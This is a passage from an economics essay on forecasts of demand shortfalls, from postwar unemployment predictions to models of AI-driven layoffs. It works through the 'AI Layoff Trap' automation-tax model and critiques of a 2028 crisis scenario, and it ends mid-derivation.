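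Samuelson explained his reasoning in *Unemployment Ahead*, published in The New Republic. The government was spending $100 billion a year, half of it borrowed, and the industries with the best prospects could not keep even a third of their wartime workers. He knew that families had put off buying cars and had saved a great deal, and that no disaster had followed the First World War, but he thought these facts would matter more once the first shock had passed. He also doubted that they would matter for long. *Expectations of a Post-WWII Depression* (Thies, 2021) reports that he thought a boom based on postponed purchases would last 18 to 24 months.

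Everett Hagen, a government economist, put numbers on the danger in 1945. Simplified a little, his method had four steps:

1. Take government spending from the official plans for winding down the war, and estimate how much investment and how many durable goods, such as cars, industry would be able to supply.
2. Use the prewar relation between income and spending to estimate what households would spend on most other things.
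3. Find the level of output at which total spending equals output, as on the island of savers.
4. Convert output into jobs, and subtract these jobs and the armed forces from the labour force. Whoever is left is unemployed.

In *Review of Economic Forecasts for the Transition Period* (1949), Michael Sapir compared Hagen's figures with the outcome. Sapir had worked on similar forecasts and wrote of "our" mistakes. Money figures below are in billions of dollars a year, and the others are in millions of people.

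| | First half of 1945 | Forecast for early 1946 | Actual, early 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 206.6 | 161.8 | 183.7 |
| Government spending | 98.2 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Private investment | 5.1 | 13.3 | 23.1 |
| Consumer spending | 103.4 | 99.5 | 121.0 |
| Labour force, including armed forces | 64.6 | 62.8 | 59.2 |
| Unemployed | 0.8 | 8.1 | 2.7 |

Hagen expected three times as many unemployed as there were. Government purchases fell even further than he had assumed, so they can't explain the good result. His errors about government and investment nearly cancelled out, so almost the whole error in output came from consumers, who spent $21.5 billion more than he expected. Some of this was due to higher prices, but Sapir calculated that the forecast was still 16 per cent too low in real terms.

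During the war, families who could not buy cars or refrigerators had saved the money instead of spending more on clothes and food. The forecasters assumed that this would continue until cars were available again. But once peace came people went shopping for whatever they could get, and by early 1946 they were spending 18 per cent more on nondurable goods than the prewar pattern implied. Sapir found that a simpler rule, based on total consumption before the war, would have worked better:

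consumption = 6.80 + 0.05t + 0.806 × disposable income

Disposable income is income after tax, and t is the number of years since 1935. Using the actual disposable income of 138 billion dollars in early 1946, this rule gives consumption of about 119 billion. The forecasters' method gives 111 billion, and the true figure was 121 billion. The simpler rule would still have removed only about 8 of the 22 billion dollars of error in the output forecast. Congress had also cut taxes more and treated veterans more generously than the forecasters assumed, which left households with more to spend.

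Lawrence Klein, another Keynesian economist, wrote in 1946 that the consumption error was large enough to lead to disastrous policy, because the forecast called for stimulus when the problem was inflation. Cochrane (2012) argues in *Negative stimulus 1946* that the problem was more basic than the choice of equation. He says people base their spending on the income they expect over many years, so no fixed schedule could link a returning soldier's spending to that year's pay. But Sapir reports that Klein's unpublished 1945 forecast, made with the same general kind of model, came far closer.

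The unemployment figure was also prone to error because Hagen calculated it by subtracting employment from the labour force. In Woytinsky, Nienstaedt and colleagues' *Comments on "Forecasting Gross National Product and Employment during the Transition Period"* (1947), the economist W. S. Woytinsky pointed out that a 3 per cent error in the labour force would be 2 million people, and a 10 per cent error in employment about 6 million more. The margin of error was therefore around 8 million, as large as the forecast itself.

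Woytinsky was one of the forecasters who were right. In an article partly reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Post-war "austerity"* (2012), he said he knew of about thirty wartime forecasts and classed roughly half as correct. The successful forecasters included Richard Bissell, Sumner Slichter and economists at the Brookings Institution. Nearly all the wrong forecasts, he wrote, came from Keynesians. Woytinsky was not a neutral judge, but Sapir, whose own forecast was wrong, thought he was probably right that the builders of mathematical models had done worst. Slichter's record is more mixed than the list suggests, since Thies notes that in 1942 he still wanted price controls, heavy taxes and government spending to avert a depression.

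In his memoir, *Stormy Passage*, Woytinsky explains that he looked for the conditions that had preceded the crash of 1929 and found many of them gone. Families and firms had large savings, and the New Deal had brought deposit insurance, support for farm prices and social security. He admits that the accuracy of his figures was largely luck and claims credit only for ruling out a major depression.

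But consumers and investors replaced only part of the government's spending. Between the first half of 1945 and early 1946, government spending fell by about $59 billion, while consumption and investment together rose by about $36 billion. Output fell, and unemployment stayed low partly because the labour force shrank by 5.4 million. Moser (2026), in *The Mystery of the Missing Depression*, thinks historians have overstated this effect, since nearly half of the 4.9 million women who took jobs during the war stayed in work. He gives most of the credit to business confidence. Sapir's figures suggest that people leaving the labour force mattered more than Moser allows. If those 5.4 million people had all kept looking for work and failed to find it, unemployment would have matched Hagen's forecast.

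The slump that Samuelson expected after the boom was also mild. Unemployment reached 7.9 per cent in the recession of 1949, according to Moser, but fell to 3 per cent by 1951, when the United States was fighting in Korea.

### The automation scare of the 1960s

American unemployment rose from 5.0 per cent in June 1959 to 7.1 per cent in May 1961. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist, *Time* magazine reported that many labour experts blamed automation and feared that new industries would employ fewer people than the old ones.

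In March 1964, President Lyndon Johnson received the boldest statement of this fear, the Ad Hoc Committee's *The Triple Revolution* (1964). Its signatories included the writer Michael Harrington and, according to Dissent's *The Triple Revolution*, the civil rights leader Bayard Rustin. They argued that "cybernation", the combination of computers with automatic machines, was giving industry an almost unlimited capacity to produce. In a passage reproduced in *A Warning from the Past*, they added that most people could buy the products only if they had a job. They therefore wanted the economy to distribute income another way, by guaranteeing an income to everyone as a right. They predicted "unprecedented economic and social disorder" if the government did not change course.

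Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress that summer. Its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, not work" and blamed the high unemployment of the late 1950s on weak demand and passive government. It explained that unemployment rises when output grows more slowly than productivity and the labour force combined, minus any fall in working hours. The commission expected productivity to grow by 2.8 per cent a year and the labour force by 1.9 per cent, and it expected hours to keep falling slowly, having recently fallen by 0.3 to 0.4 per cent a year. Output would therefore have to grow by more than 4 per cent a year just to keep unemployment steady, a rate it had seldom sustained.

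The commission's best evidence was that unemployment fell from 5.1 to 4.0 per cent while it worked, even though technology kept advancing. The fall followed a tax cut in 1964, and spending on the Vietnam War later helped. Unemployment did reach 8.5 per cent in 1975, near the end of the ten years that Congress had asked the commission to consider. But productivity was growing more slowly by then, and one would expect it to grow faster if automation were to blame.

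Many displaced workers still fared badly. Farm employment fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964, and the commission wrote that too many of those who left had "exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto". Many were Black workers who reached the cities just as the factory jobs open to them were becoming scarcer.

Leontief, reviewing the report in The New York Review of Books in December 1966, thought it had avoided the hard question. He imagined a commission in 1907 on the future of horses. The number of American horses had long been rising, and they were working shorter hours and eating more oats. The commission would have predicted that these trends would continue and perhaps recommended measures to increase demand. The horse population peaked in 1910 at about 20 million, and then cars, trucks and tractors replaced horses, which no amount of deficit spending could have prevented.

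### From Leontief to Summers

By the 1980s Leontief, who had since won the Nobel Prize in economics, thought that machines were starting to replace people as they had replaced horses. In a 1982 article, reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), he argued that machines had once replaced muscle but were now taking over the functions of the nervous system, in offices as well as factories, so past experience was no longer a reliable guide. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), he predicted that human labour would lose its place as the most important factor of production.

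American employment instead rose from about 100 million in 1982 to about 137 million in 2000. But Leontief had set no date, and his detailed projections were milder than his metaphor. In the mid-1980s, he and Faye Duchin estimated that by 2000 automation would reduce the labour needed to produce a given set of goods by about a tenth. His main worry, as in 1966, was how income would be divided between workers and owners, so job growth doesn't fully address it.

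Martin Ford, a software entrepreneur, revived the warning that demand could collapse in *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009). Ford asks the reader to picture consumers as lights in a dark tunnel, each as bright as the consumer's purchasing power. Firms that automate put out some of the lights, and eventually too few customers remain to keep the firms in business. Ford was applying Sismondi's argument to computers, and like the signatories of 1964 he wanted the state to provide people with an income. American unemployment fell from 10 per cent when the book appeared to 3.5 per cent by late 2019. But Ford was writing about decades to come, so the record of one decade can't show whether he was right.

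In November 2013, the economist Lawrence Summers revived Hansen's idea to explain why rich countries were recovering so slowly from the financial crisis. The slump had begun with household debt and near-zero interest rates, but Summers suspected a more permanent problem. Even the housing bubble before 2008 had not overheated the American economy, which suggested that the natural rate of interest had been falling for years and might now be well below zero. He suggested several causes, including slower population growth, cheaper equipment, which needed less investment, and a shift of income towards people who save more of it.

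Events largely fitted this account for the next six years. Inflation stayed low in most rich countries even though their central banks kept interest rates near or below zero for much of that time. After the pandemic, governments spent heavily, American inflation passed 9 per cent in 2022, and the Federal Reserve raised its rate above 5 per cent without causing a slump. This can be read as refuting the account, or as evidence that large government deficits, the remedy Hansen and Summers themselves proposed, work. Either way, weak demand was clearly no longer the immediate problem.

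### How far the record applies to AI

| Forecast | Why demand or jobs would fall short | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sismondi, 1819 | Machines and low wages | Repeated slumps, long-run growth |
| Malthus, 1820 | Too much saving | The same |
| Hansen, 1938 | Too few outlets for investment | Investment boom after 1945 |
| Samuelson and Hagen, 1943–45 | End of war spending | Low unemployment, high inflation |
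| Ad Hoc Committee, 1964 | Computers and automation | Unemployment of 4 per cent by 1966 |
| Leontief, 1980s | Machines doing mental work | Many more jobs by 2000 |
| Ford, 2009 | Computers and robots | Many more jobs by 2019 |
| Summers, 2013 | Too much saving, too little investment | Weak demand until 2020, then inflation |

Machines were the predicted cause of the shortfall in only four of these eight forecasts, a small sample, and two of those four had no deadline. If each forecast of this kind had a one in four chance of coming true, all four would still fail almost a third of the time (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32). Adding the other four forecasts makes the sample larger but less relevant, since a mistake about how veterans would spend their savings is weak evidence about automation.

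The forecasts are not independent either. Fogel (2005), in *Reconsidering Expectations of Economic Growth After World War II*, finds that predictions about economic development made at the end of the war were uniformly too pessimistic. People who have just lived through the same depression are likely to make the same mistake, so their errors should count as closer to one failure than several.

Some forecasts may also have failed because people took them seriously, much as governments kept predictions about the ozone layer from coming true by banning CFCs. The usual example is the 1964 tax cut, although *The Triple Revolution* did not prompt it. Johnson signed the cut in February, a month before he received the memorandum, and the cut's main advocates were economists who blamed unemployment on weak demand. The wider fear of lasting unemployment did help to bring the cut about, and without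 the cut the commission might have written a gloomier report.

The connection is weaker in 1945. Some critics claimed that the gloomy forecasts had frightened the government into cutting taxes and relaxing price controls too soon, but Sapir thought economists had much less influence. Woytinsky's reasons for optimism are more relevant. Deposit insurance and social security, which were created because of an earlier collapse, made another one less likely. So the years since 1945 mostly show how demand behaves in countries that have such protections and governments willing to spend or cut taxes in a slump. Anyone who relies on this record to dismiss worries about AI assumes that governments will again respond in time.

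AI may not belong in this group. Earlier machines took over some tasks but people remained better at others, so displaced workers, or at least their children, could find other work. In the 1980s Leontief thought that a machine could in principle replace anyone who worked by following specific instructions, according to a passage reproduced in Fabius Maximus (2015). That still left a great deal of work that nobody knew how to reduce to instructions. Current AI systems learn from examples and can do much of that work too. If they come to do most of what people can do, including the new jobs that growth creates, displaced workers can no longer count on finding other work.

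Conversable Economist is wary of such claims, because people have often thought their own time unique and looked mistaken a decade later. Leontief is an example. That record is a good reason to demand evidence that AI can replace most skills, but it doesn't show that no machine ever will, since the same argument about horses would have been right every year until 1910.

The American economy kept growing as horses lost their work, and drivers soon spent more on petrol than anyone had ever spent on forage. Leontief added that any horse that owned shares or land would have prospered. His fable therefore supports Ricardo's fear that machines can ruin people who live by their labour, but not the idea that the machines' owners will run out of customers. That would happen only if the owners also left much of their new income unspent and uninvested. British owners did not do so during the Engels'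 pause, but wages were still a large part of all income then, so nobody has yet seen whether owners' spending could sustain an economy in which most people earn nothing.

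## Why each firm may automate more than is good for all firms

Sismondi feared in 1819 that manufacturers who replace workers with machines shrink their own market. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model this effect in *The AI Layoff Trap* (March 2026, revised June 2026). In the model, firms keep automating even when they foresee the lost sales, and the equations show how much each firm automates and what that costs them.

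### Where a firm stops

Several identical firms make the same product. Each has a fixed number of task-positions, meaning units of work that either a person or an AI system can do. A position yields one unit of output either way, so automation changes a firm's costs but not its output. The values below come from Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's main illustration, with money measured in wages.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
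|---|---|---|
| N | number of firms | 7 |
| w | wage for one task | 1 |
| c | cost of having AI do the task | 0.3 |
| s = w − c | saving per automated task | 0.7 |
| λ | share of their income that workers spend on this product | 0.5 |
| η | share of the lost wage that a displaced worker recovers, from a new job or from benefits | 0.3 |
| ℓ = λ(1 − η)w | spending on the product that disappears with each automated task | 0.35 |
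| k | friction: how steeply the cost of fitting AI into the firm rises | 1 |
| α | share of its tasks that a firm automates | the firm's choice |

A displaced worker loses 0.7 in income and would have spent half of it on the product, so total sales fall by 0.35. All seven firms sell at the same price and share this loss equally. The firm that automated therefore loses only 0.05, which is ℓ ÷ N.

Firms automate the easiest tasks first. Once a firm has automated a share α of its tasks, fitting AI to the next one costs kα, so it costs 0.1 when a tenth of the tasks are done and 0.65 when 65 per cent are. The firm carries on until this cost uses up what it gains from the next task:

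kα = s − ℓ/N, so α = (s − ℓ/N) ÷ k = (0.7 − 0.05) ÷ 1 = 0.65

If the seven firms decided together, they would count the whole loss of sales:

α = (s − ℓ) ÷ k = (0.7 − 0.35) ÷ 1 = 0.35

(If a formula gives a number below 0 or above 1, firms automate nothing or everything.)

Each firm automates 65 per cent of its tasks, although all the firms would earn the most if each automated 35 per cent. The first formula does not depend on what rivals do, so automating 65 per cent is a dominant strategy. A firm that refused to automate while its six rivals went ahead would lose 0.195 per task-position in sales and save nothing.

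Excess automation grows with the number of competing firms. A monopolist would automate 35 per cent of its tasks, which is the joint optimum, because all the lost sales would be its own. Two firms would automate 52.5 per cent of their tasks, seven would automate 65 per cent, and a very large number would approach 70 per cent, twice the optimum.

### Worse than the optimum is not worse than before

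TMCnet's *New BU Research Reveals an "AI Layoff Trap" That Harms Both Workers* (2026), a press release from Boston University, announces harm to workers and firms alike. For firms, that depends on the comparison. When all of them automate a share α, each firm's profit per task-position changes by:

(s − ℓ)α − (k/2)α²

| Tasks automated | Change in profit per position | Workers' income per position |
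|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| 35 per cent (joint optimum) | +0.061 | 0.755 |
| 65 per cent (what firms choose) | +0.016 | 0.545 |
| 100 per cent | −0.150 | 0.3 |

The race to automate leaves each firm 0.045 per position worse off than joint restraint would, but still 0.016 better off than before any firm automated. Workers lose almost half of their income. They would lose a quarter even at the joint optimum, which is optimal only for owners. Under the model's formula, a planner who valued a worker's dollar at least half as much as an owner's would allow no automation.

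Firms can also end up poorer than they started. Without friction, every firm automates everything, and profit per position changes by s − ℓ. Profit therefore falls whenever s is below ℓ, as in the opening section's example, where two firms each saved 3 and destroyed sales of 4. With the other values in the table unchanged, s is below ℓ only if AI costs more than 65 per cent of the wage.

With friction, firms can lose even when s is above ℓ, because they also pay for integration that they would jointly have avoided. As long as they automate only part of their work, the race leaves them poorer than before if:

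s < ℓ × (2 − 1/N)

Here the right-hand side is 0.65, so the saving of 0.7 is only slightly larger. If AI cost 0.4 per task instead of 0.3, firms would automate 55 per cent of their tasks and earn 0.014 per position less than before. So the firms most likely to reduce their own profits are those adopting AI that barely saves them money. Once s exceeds ℓ, cheaper AI raises profits, even though more people lose their jobs.

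The result depends even more on how much income displaced workers recover.

| Share of lost wages recovered (η) | Firms automate | Joint optimum | Change in profit from the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 20% | −0.072 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 35% | +0.016 |
| 0.6 | 67% | 50% | +0.110 |
| 1 | 70% | 70% | +0.245 |
| 1.2 | 71% | 80% | +0.316 |

If workers recover less than about a quarter of their lost wages, the race to automate leaves firms worse off than before. At η = 1, no spending disappears, so each firm's best choice is also best for all firms. Above 1, where displaced workers find better-paid jobs, firms automate too little. The firms' own choice hardly changes across the table because each firm bears only a seventh of the effect of its automation on spending.

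### Why basic income, profit taxes and promises fail

In this model, a policy reduces over-automation only if it changes what a firm gains from automating one more task, so several popular proposals would not reduce it.

A universal basic income, paid to everyone out of general taxation, raises a firm's sales by the same amount whether it automates everything or nothing. It gives people more to live on but leaves s and ℓ unchanged. It may increase automation, since higher sales attract new firms, and firms hold back less on automation when they have more competitors. Payments that go only to displaced workers work differently, because they raise η.

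A tax on profits fails to curb excessive automation because it doesn't change which level of automation is most profitable for a firm. If the government takes 30 per cent of a firm's profit, the level of automation that maximizes the full profit also maximizes the 70 per cent the firm keeps.

Giving workers shares in their companies reduces automation slightly, because workers spend part of the profits on the product. But even if workers received all the profits, automation would only fall from 65 to 61 per cent. Firms would not give workers shares voluntarily, because a firm that gives its workers a dollar gets back about 7 cents in sales. Workers spend half of the dollar on the product, and seven firms share those sales.

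Suppose all seven firms promise to stop at 35 per cent and one breaks its word. The cheat's gain rises from 0.061 to 0.106 per position, while the gain of the other six drops to 0.046. Rivals cannot easily see how much of a firm's work AI is doing, and punishing a cheat would not undo investments it has already made. A merger of all seven would solve the problem but create a monopoly.

### A tax on each automated task

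Bill Gates suggested taxing robots in 2017. As London Futurists' *The AI Automation Layoff Trap*, a podcast episode with both economists, points out, this was an example of a Pigouvian tax. The economist Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920 that people should pay a tax equal to the harm they do to others. An automating firm takes six sevenths of the lost sales from its rivals, so the right tax per automated task is:

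τ = ℓ × (1 − 1/N) = 0.35 × 6/7 = 0.30

The firm now stops at 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.35, the joint optimum.

The tax raises 0.105 per task-position, and whether firms gain from it depends on where that money goes. If the government returns the money to firms in equal lump sums, each firm earns the full 0.061. If the money leaves the sector, firms end up 0.044 below their starting point, which is worse than the untaxed race.

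Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would rather spend the revenue on displaced workers, for example on retraining that raises η and so reduces the tax needed later. If the government instead pays the revenue directly to the workers and automation stays at 35 per cent, the workers spend half of it on the product and firms finish about 0.009 ahead, slightly less than they get from the race. Owners therefore have a reason to oppose the version of the tax that does most for workers, at least until retraining raises η.

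Mandatory severance may also work. Like a tax, a severance payment for each automated task would reduce what firms gain from automating the next one. By the model's formulas, a payment of about 0.32 would bring automation down to 35 per cent. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas list severance among the remedies that only narrow the gap, but they measure the gap from the even lower rate that firms paying severance would jointly prefer.

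An automation tax would be hard to administer because officials would have to decide which tasks a firm had automated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think officials could make a rough estimate from payroll records, purchasing records and compulsory reporting. A country that acted alone might also drive work abroad, so they suggest international coordination or a charge at the border, like those used in carbon policy.

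The case for the tax disappears if AI becomes very easy to install. When friction falls from 1 to 0.35 and nothing else changes, the joint optimum rises to 100 per cent. Firms acting together would then also replace everybody, so there is no excess automation for the tax to correct. In that situation, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a basic income funded by a tax on profits. Neither policy could stop the race, but both are suited to the remaining problem of who gets the income.

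### Lower prices with the same output

In this model, each position produces one unit whether a worker or a machine fills it, so lost demand lowers the price but never the quantity produced and sold. With one task-position per firm and the paper's figure of 10 for spending from other sources, automating 65 per cent of tasks lowers the price by 12 per cent. Firms lose that money, but their customers keep it. The model includes wages and profits but not the customers' gain.

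Lower prices only partly offset the workers' lost income. Their income is 28 per cent lower under the race than under joint restraint, while the price is only 6 per cent lower. But the lower price weakens the claim that the firms' loss is a loss to society.

Counting goods instead of money suggests another source of waste. Suppose displaced workers recover the 0.3 by doing other work, and their pay roughly matches what they produce. For each automated task, society then gains 0.3 in new output but spends 0.3 on the AI, plus the cost of installing it. Society ends up slightly worse off, although the firm has saved 0.7 before installation costs. If the 0.3 comes from benefits and the workers are idle, the loss is larger. By this count, the waste arises because displaced workers cannot find work as useful as their old jobs, and it would occur even if no firm lost a sale.

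Sales cannot fall to zero in the model either. Even if firms automate everything, outside buyers still spend and displaced workers still have the income they recovered. With the same figures, total spending falls by 18 per cent. The model therefore cannot produce the boundless productivity and zero demand that the paper warns about. It also covers only one period, so it cannot show a downward spiral.

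### One sector, and owners who buy nothing

In the basic model, workers spend half of their income on the product of the sector that employs them, which is far too much for a single industry. Customer-support staff, for example, spend almost none of their pay on customer support. If workers in the model spent 5 per cent, seven firms would automate 69.5 per cent of their tasks, while the best level for the firms as a group would be 66.5 per cent.

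Most of the lost spending would then hit firms in other industries, which the model leaves out. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore call the single-sector assumption conservative, and it may well understate the total damage. But spreading the losses across industries also undermines their prediction that fragmented industries will over-automate most. A monopolist in customer support would lose so few of its own sales through layoffs that it would automate almost as much as small competitors would. Only a firm that sold nearly everything workers buy would have a strong reason to hold back.

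The basic model also assumes that owners spend nothing on the product, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas extend it to let owners spend a share of their profits on it. If they spend half, firms behave as though they had four competitors instead of seven, and automation falls from 65 to 61 per cent. The joint optimum stays at 35 per cent. The effect on profits is larger because the owners' spending comes back to firms as sales, which raises the gain from the race from 0.016 to 0.054 per position.

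Without friction, owners' spending fully makes up for the spending lost from workers once owners spend a share ℓ/s of their profits on the product, which is a half in this example. If s is below ℓ, which is also when firms end up poorer than before, the required share exceeds 100 per cent, so owners' spending cannot make up for the loss.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that owners would spend that much, because rich people already have the ordinary goods they want and put extra income into luxuries, savings and assets. They add that a company with factories, staff and a brand built for the mass market can't quickly switch to making luxuries such as yachts. This is plausible for the firms that lose customers, but it doesn't show that firms as a group lose, because other firms make the luxuries. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede that if interest rates can fall freely, other people borrow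 and spend what the rich save, and the loss needs no corrective tax.

### Better AI, lower wages and new firms

In another extension, AI produces more than the person it replaces. A firm that automates more than its rivals then has more to sell and gains a larger market share. But all firms do the same, so their shares end up equal. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place.

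Suppose AI produces 20 per cent more per task, with one position per firm and outside spending of 10 as before. Automation then rises to 89 per cent, and profit falls to 0.08 below its starting level. The joint optimum remains 35 per cent because total spending depends on wages, so additional output only lowers the price. Better AI leaves the firms with less profit in this case, but their customers get 18 per cent more goods for less money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that the result does not imply that better AI lowers welfare overall.

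Falling wages are a more familiar limit on automation. If layoffs push the wage from 1 down to 0.8, AI saves only 0.5 per task, and firms automate 46 per cent of their tasks. The joint optimum also falls, to 22 per cent, so a gap remains. The gap closes completely if wages fall to 0.3, the cost of AI, because replacing people then saves nothing, but workers who keep their jobs would be worse off.

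The entry and exit of firms does not solve the problem either, because in any market with several firms, each bears only a fraction of the lost sales. In one frictionless case with s below ℓ, newcomers stay out because one more competitor would give every firm an incentive to automate, and the resulting race would wipe out the newcomer's profit. The existing firms therefore stay few, automate nothing and earn comfortable margins.

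### Displaced workers who cannot borrow

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2022) supports a similar policy with a different argument. It starts from two difficulties for displaced workers, who take a long time to move to a new occupation and can borrow only a limited amount in the meantime.

A clerk might lose a job paying 40,000 dollars, retrain for two years and then earn 45,000. Borrowing against the later salary would get the clerk through those two years without much hardship, but a clerk who can't get a loan has to cut back on essentials. When a firm decides how fast to automate, it weighs its costs now against its profits later, but ignores that its former workers lose income just when they can least replace it. Firms therefore automate too fast, and a government can improve the outcome by taxing automation to slow it down.

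In their quantitative model, Beraja and Zorzi find that the best policy raises welfare by 4 per cent, and that slowing automation brings important gains even when social insurance is generous. The tax could end after roughly 40 years, when displaced workers have found new jobs or retired. In their slides, Beraja and Zorzi contrast their argument with earlier ones for taxing robots, which treated automation as efficient and relied on the government's wish to redistribute income. Their own argument holds even if the government has no such wish.

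The two models differ on who is harmed and under what conditions. The problem Beraja and Zorzi describe exists even if there is only one firm, but it would disappear if displaced workers could borrow freely. In the layoffs model, credit doesn't change firms' incentives, but the problem disappears under monopoly. Beraja and Zorzi have the stronger case for slowing automation, because it doesn't depend on firms losing customers or on ignoring the benefit of lower prices. However, their case gives companies no reason to want the tax, since in their model it is workers who gain from slower automation.

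### Objections from the left, and a test

The newsletter Unpopular Front describes *The AI Layoff Trap* as Karl Marx's idea of coercive competition restated in the language of conventional economics. On this view, firms adopt AI because they cannot survive otherwise, and together they destroy the wages their sales depend on. The newsletter argues that a tax is too mild to fix such a deep fault and calls for society to coordinate investment instead. It also cites the economist James Crotty, who argued that firms often make huge investments for fear that a competitor will do so first.

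The basic model involves less coercion than this suggests, because automating is a dominant strategy and fear of rivals plays no part in a firm's decision. The extension with more productive AI is closer to Marx and Crotty, because there firms also compete for one another's customers. In the model, a tax at the right rate fully corrects the excess automation, so the case for planning investment has to rest on something the model leaves out, such as the uncertainty Crotty describes about whether an investment will be profitable.

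Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe a structural weakness and do not claim that firms are already caught in the trap. They note that employers cited AI for only about 55,000 of the more than one million job cuts announced in the United States in 2025. Even that number may overstate AI's role. A reader commenting on Unpopular Front's article suspects that employers are starting to use AI as a convenient excuse, as retail chains used shoplifting when they wanted to close unprofitable stores.

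Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose looking for falling profits during mass layoffs, since a technology that cuts costs should normally raise profits. Falling profits would be some evidence of the trap, though an ordinary recession also brings layoffs and lower profits. Rising profits would not rule out the trap. With the paper's illustrative numbers, firms automate almost twice as much as is good for them and still earn slightly more than before.

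## Whether AI layoffs can shrink the whole economy

The layoffs model in the previous section covers a single industry. Showing that layoffs can shrink a whole economy is harder, because money that one industry loses may be spent in another.

### A crisis dated June 2028

*The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence*, published in February 2026 by the investment-research firm CitriniResearch, is the most popular version of the claim. It is written as a memo dated 30 June 2028, by which time American unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent and share prices have fallen 38 per cent from their October 2026 peak. The firm called this "a scenario, not a prediction", but it unsettled investors. The Dow Jones index fell by 800 points the following Monday, and Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, thinks the essay may have contributed. He compares it to the radio play about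 invading Martians that frightened Americans in 1938.

The imagined crisis unfolds roughly as follows:

1. Companies use AI to replace office staff and expensive software subscriptions.
2. Software firms sell licences per employee, so a client that lays off 15 per cent of its staff also cancels 15 per cent of its licences. The software firms then replace their own staff with AI to save money.
3. Laid-off workers take worse jobs. A product manager who earned 180,000 dollars ends up driving for Uber for 45,000, and the newcomers push down pay for the drivers who were already there.
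4. Companies that sell to consumers lose sales and buy more AI to protect their profits, which leads to more layoffs.
5. Homeowners with excellent credit records struggle to repay their mortgages, and loans to software companies go bad.

The CitriniResearch essay states a collective-harm argument directly: "Each company's individual response was rational. The collective result was catastrophic." It adds that the layoffs hit high earners, and that the top tenth of American earners account for more than half of all consumer spending. In the essay, the labour share, the fraction of national income paid to workers, falls from 56 to 46 per cent in four years. The essay describes the result as a feedback loop with "no natural brake".

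### Following the money

In the scenario, a company that used to spend 100 million dollars a year on staff and 5 million on AI now spends 70 million on staff and 20 million on AI. Its staff lose 30 million. AI suppliers gain 15 million, and the other 15 million goes to the company's owners, or to its customers if competition forces prices down. CitriniResearch traces the effects of the staff's loss but says little about the 30 million that others gain.

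CitriniResearch calls the missing part "Ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates. (GDP, or gross domestic product, is the usual measure of a country's output.) Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, answers that no such thing exists, because every dollar of output is a dollar of income for somebody. The trading firm Citadel Securities, in *2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026), makes the same point with the identity that underlies the national accounts:

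output = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Measured output therefore can't rise while every kind of spending falls. If AI raises output and workers buy less, somebody else must be buying more, even if it is only companies buying computer chips.

The identity rules out Ghost GDP, but it doesn't rule out a fall in output. It also holds in a slump, when output and spending fall together, as they did on the island of savers. In the scenario, the American economy is shrinking by the second quarter of 2027, which is consistent with the identity.

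The essay puts consumer spending at 70 per cent of GDP, so if it fell by 5 per cent, other spending would have to rise by 3.5 per cent of GDP to make up the difference. Citadel Securities put investment in AI at about 2 per cent of GDP in February 2026. To make up the difference alone, that investment would have to rise to about 5.5 per cent of GDP, and all of the increase would have to be spent on goods and services made in the United States.

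Krugman expects consumers to fill much of the gap. If AI makes goods cheaper, people who keep their jobs can afford more, and he sees no reason why disrupting one part of the economy should reduce total spending. He allows an exception if the people and firms who lose from AI carry heavy debts, because they may then have to cut their spending by more than the winners increase theirs. A slump starts this way in his earlier model with Eggertsson, and the second half of the scenario leads to the same problem. Krugman sees no evidence that the losers are that deeply in debt.

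The scenario's mortgages are also safer than they sound. The borrowers made down payments of a fifth of the price, so a lender who repossesses a house generally recovers the loan unless the house has lost about a fifth of its value. In the scenario, San Francisco house prices have fallen by 11 per cent.

### Brakes that depend on scarce computing power

Albrecht argues that prices act as the brake this loop is said to lack. When routine office work becomes cheap, customers spend the savings on more of it or on something else. He accepts that panics and downward spirals happen, but thinks anyone who predicts one must explain why falling prices would not stop it.

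Citadel Securities describes a more specific limit on layoffs. Replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more computing power than companies use today. That demand would raise its price, and firms would stop replacing people once a machine cost more than a worker. This limit may take effect late. In the scenario, an AI agent that can do the product manager's job costs $200 a month, or $2,400 a year. That price would have to rise 75-fold before the manager was cheaper at the old salary, and about 19-fold even if the manager accepted a driver's pay.

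Albrecht also argues that people will always have something worth selling. Suppose AI is 100 times as productive as a person at writing software and 10 times as productive at caring for patients. To provide the same amount of care, the AI gives up ten times as much software as a person does, so it makes sense to leave the care to people. This principle, comparative advantage, is correct, but it doesn't guarantee a decent wage. If an hour of the AI's time costs 20 dollars and provides as much care as ten hours of human work, nobody will pay a carer more than 2 dollars an hour. People earn well in this example only if the AI's time is expensive, so this argument, like the previous one, depends on computing power being scarce.

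*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) shows how a slump could follow when machines take over only a few per cent of the economy's work. The conditions that Citadel Securities considers necessary for a lasting slump are therefore too demanding: faster AI adoption, almost complete replacement of human labour, no government response, hardly any new investment and unlimited computing power.

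### The same technology in a slump and a boom

In the model, 90% of households are workers, who spend everything they earn. The other 10% own all the capital (machines, buildings and software), value wealth for its own sake, and save a larger share of their income as they grow richer. Capital performs a fraction J of all tasks, and people perform the rest. J also equals capital's share of income, and advances in AI raise it from 0.40 to 0.43.

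Total output Y equals total spending, and workers spend their whole share of it:

Y = (1 − J) × Y + owners' consumption + investment

Subtracting the workers' share from both sides leaves:

J × Y = owners' consumption + investment

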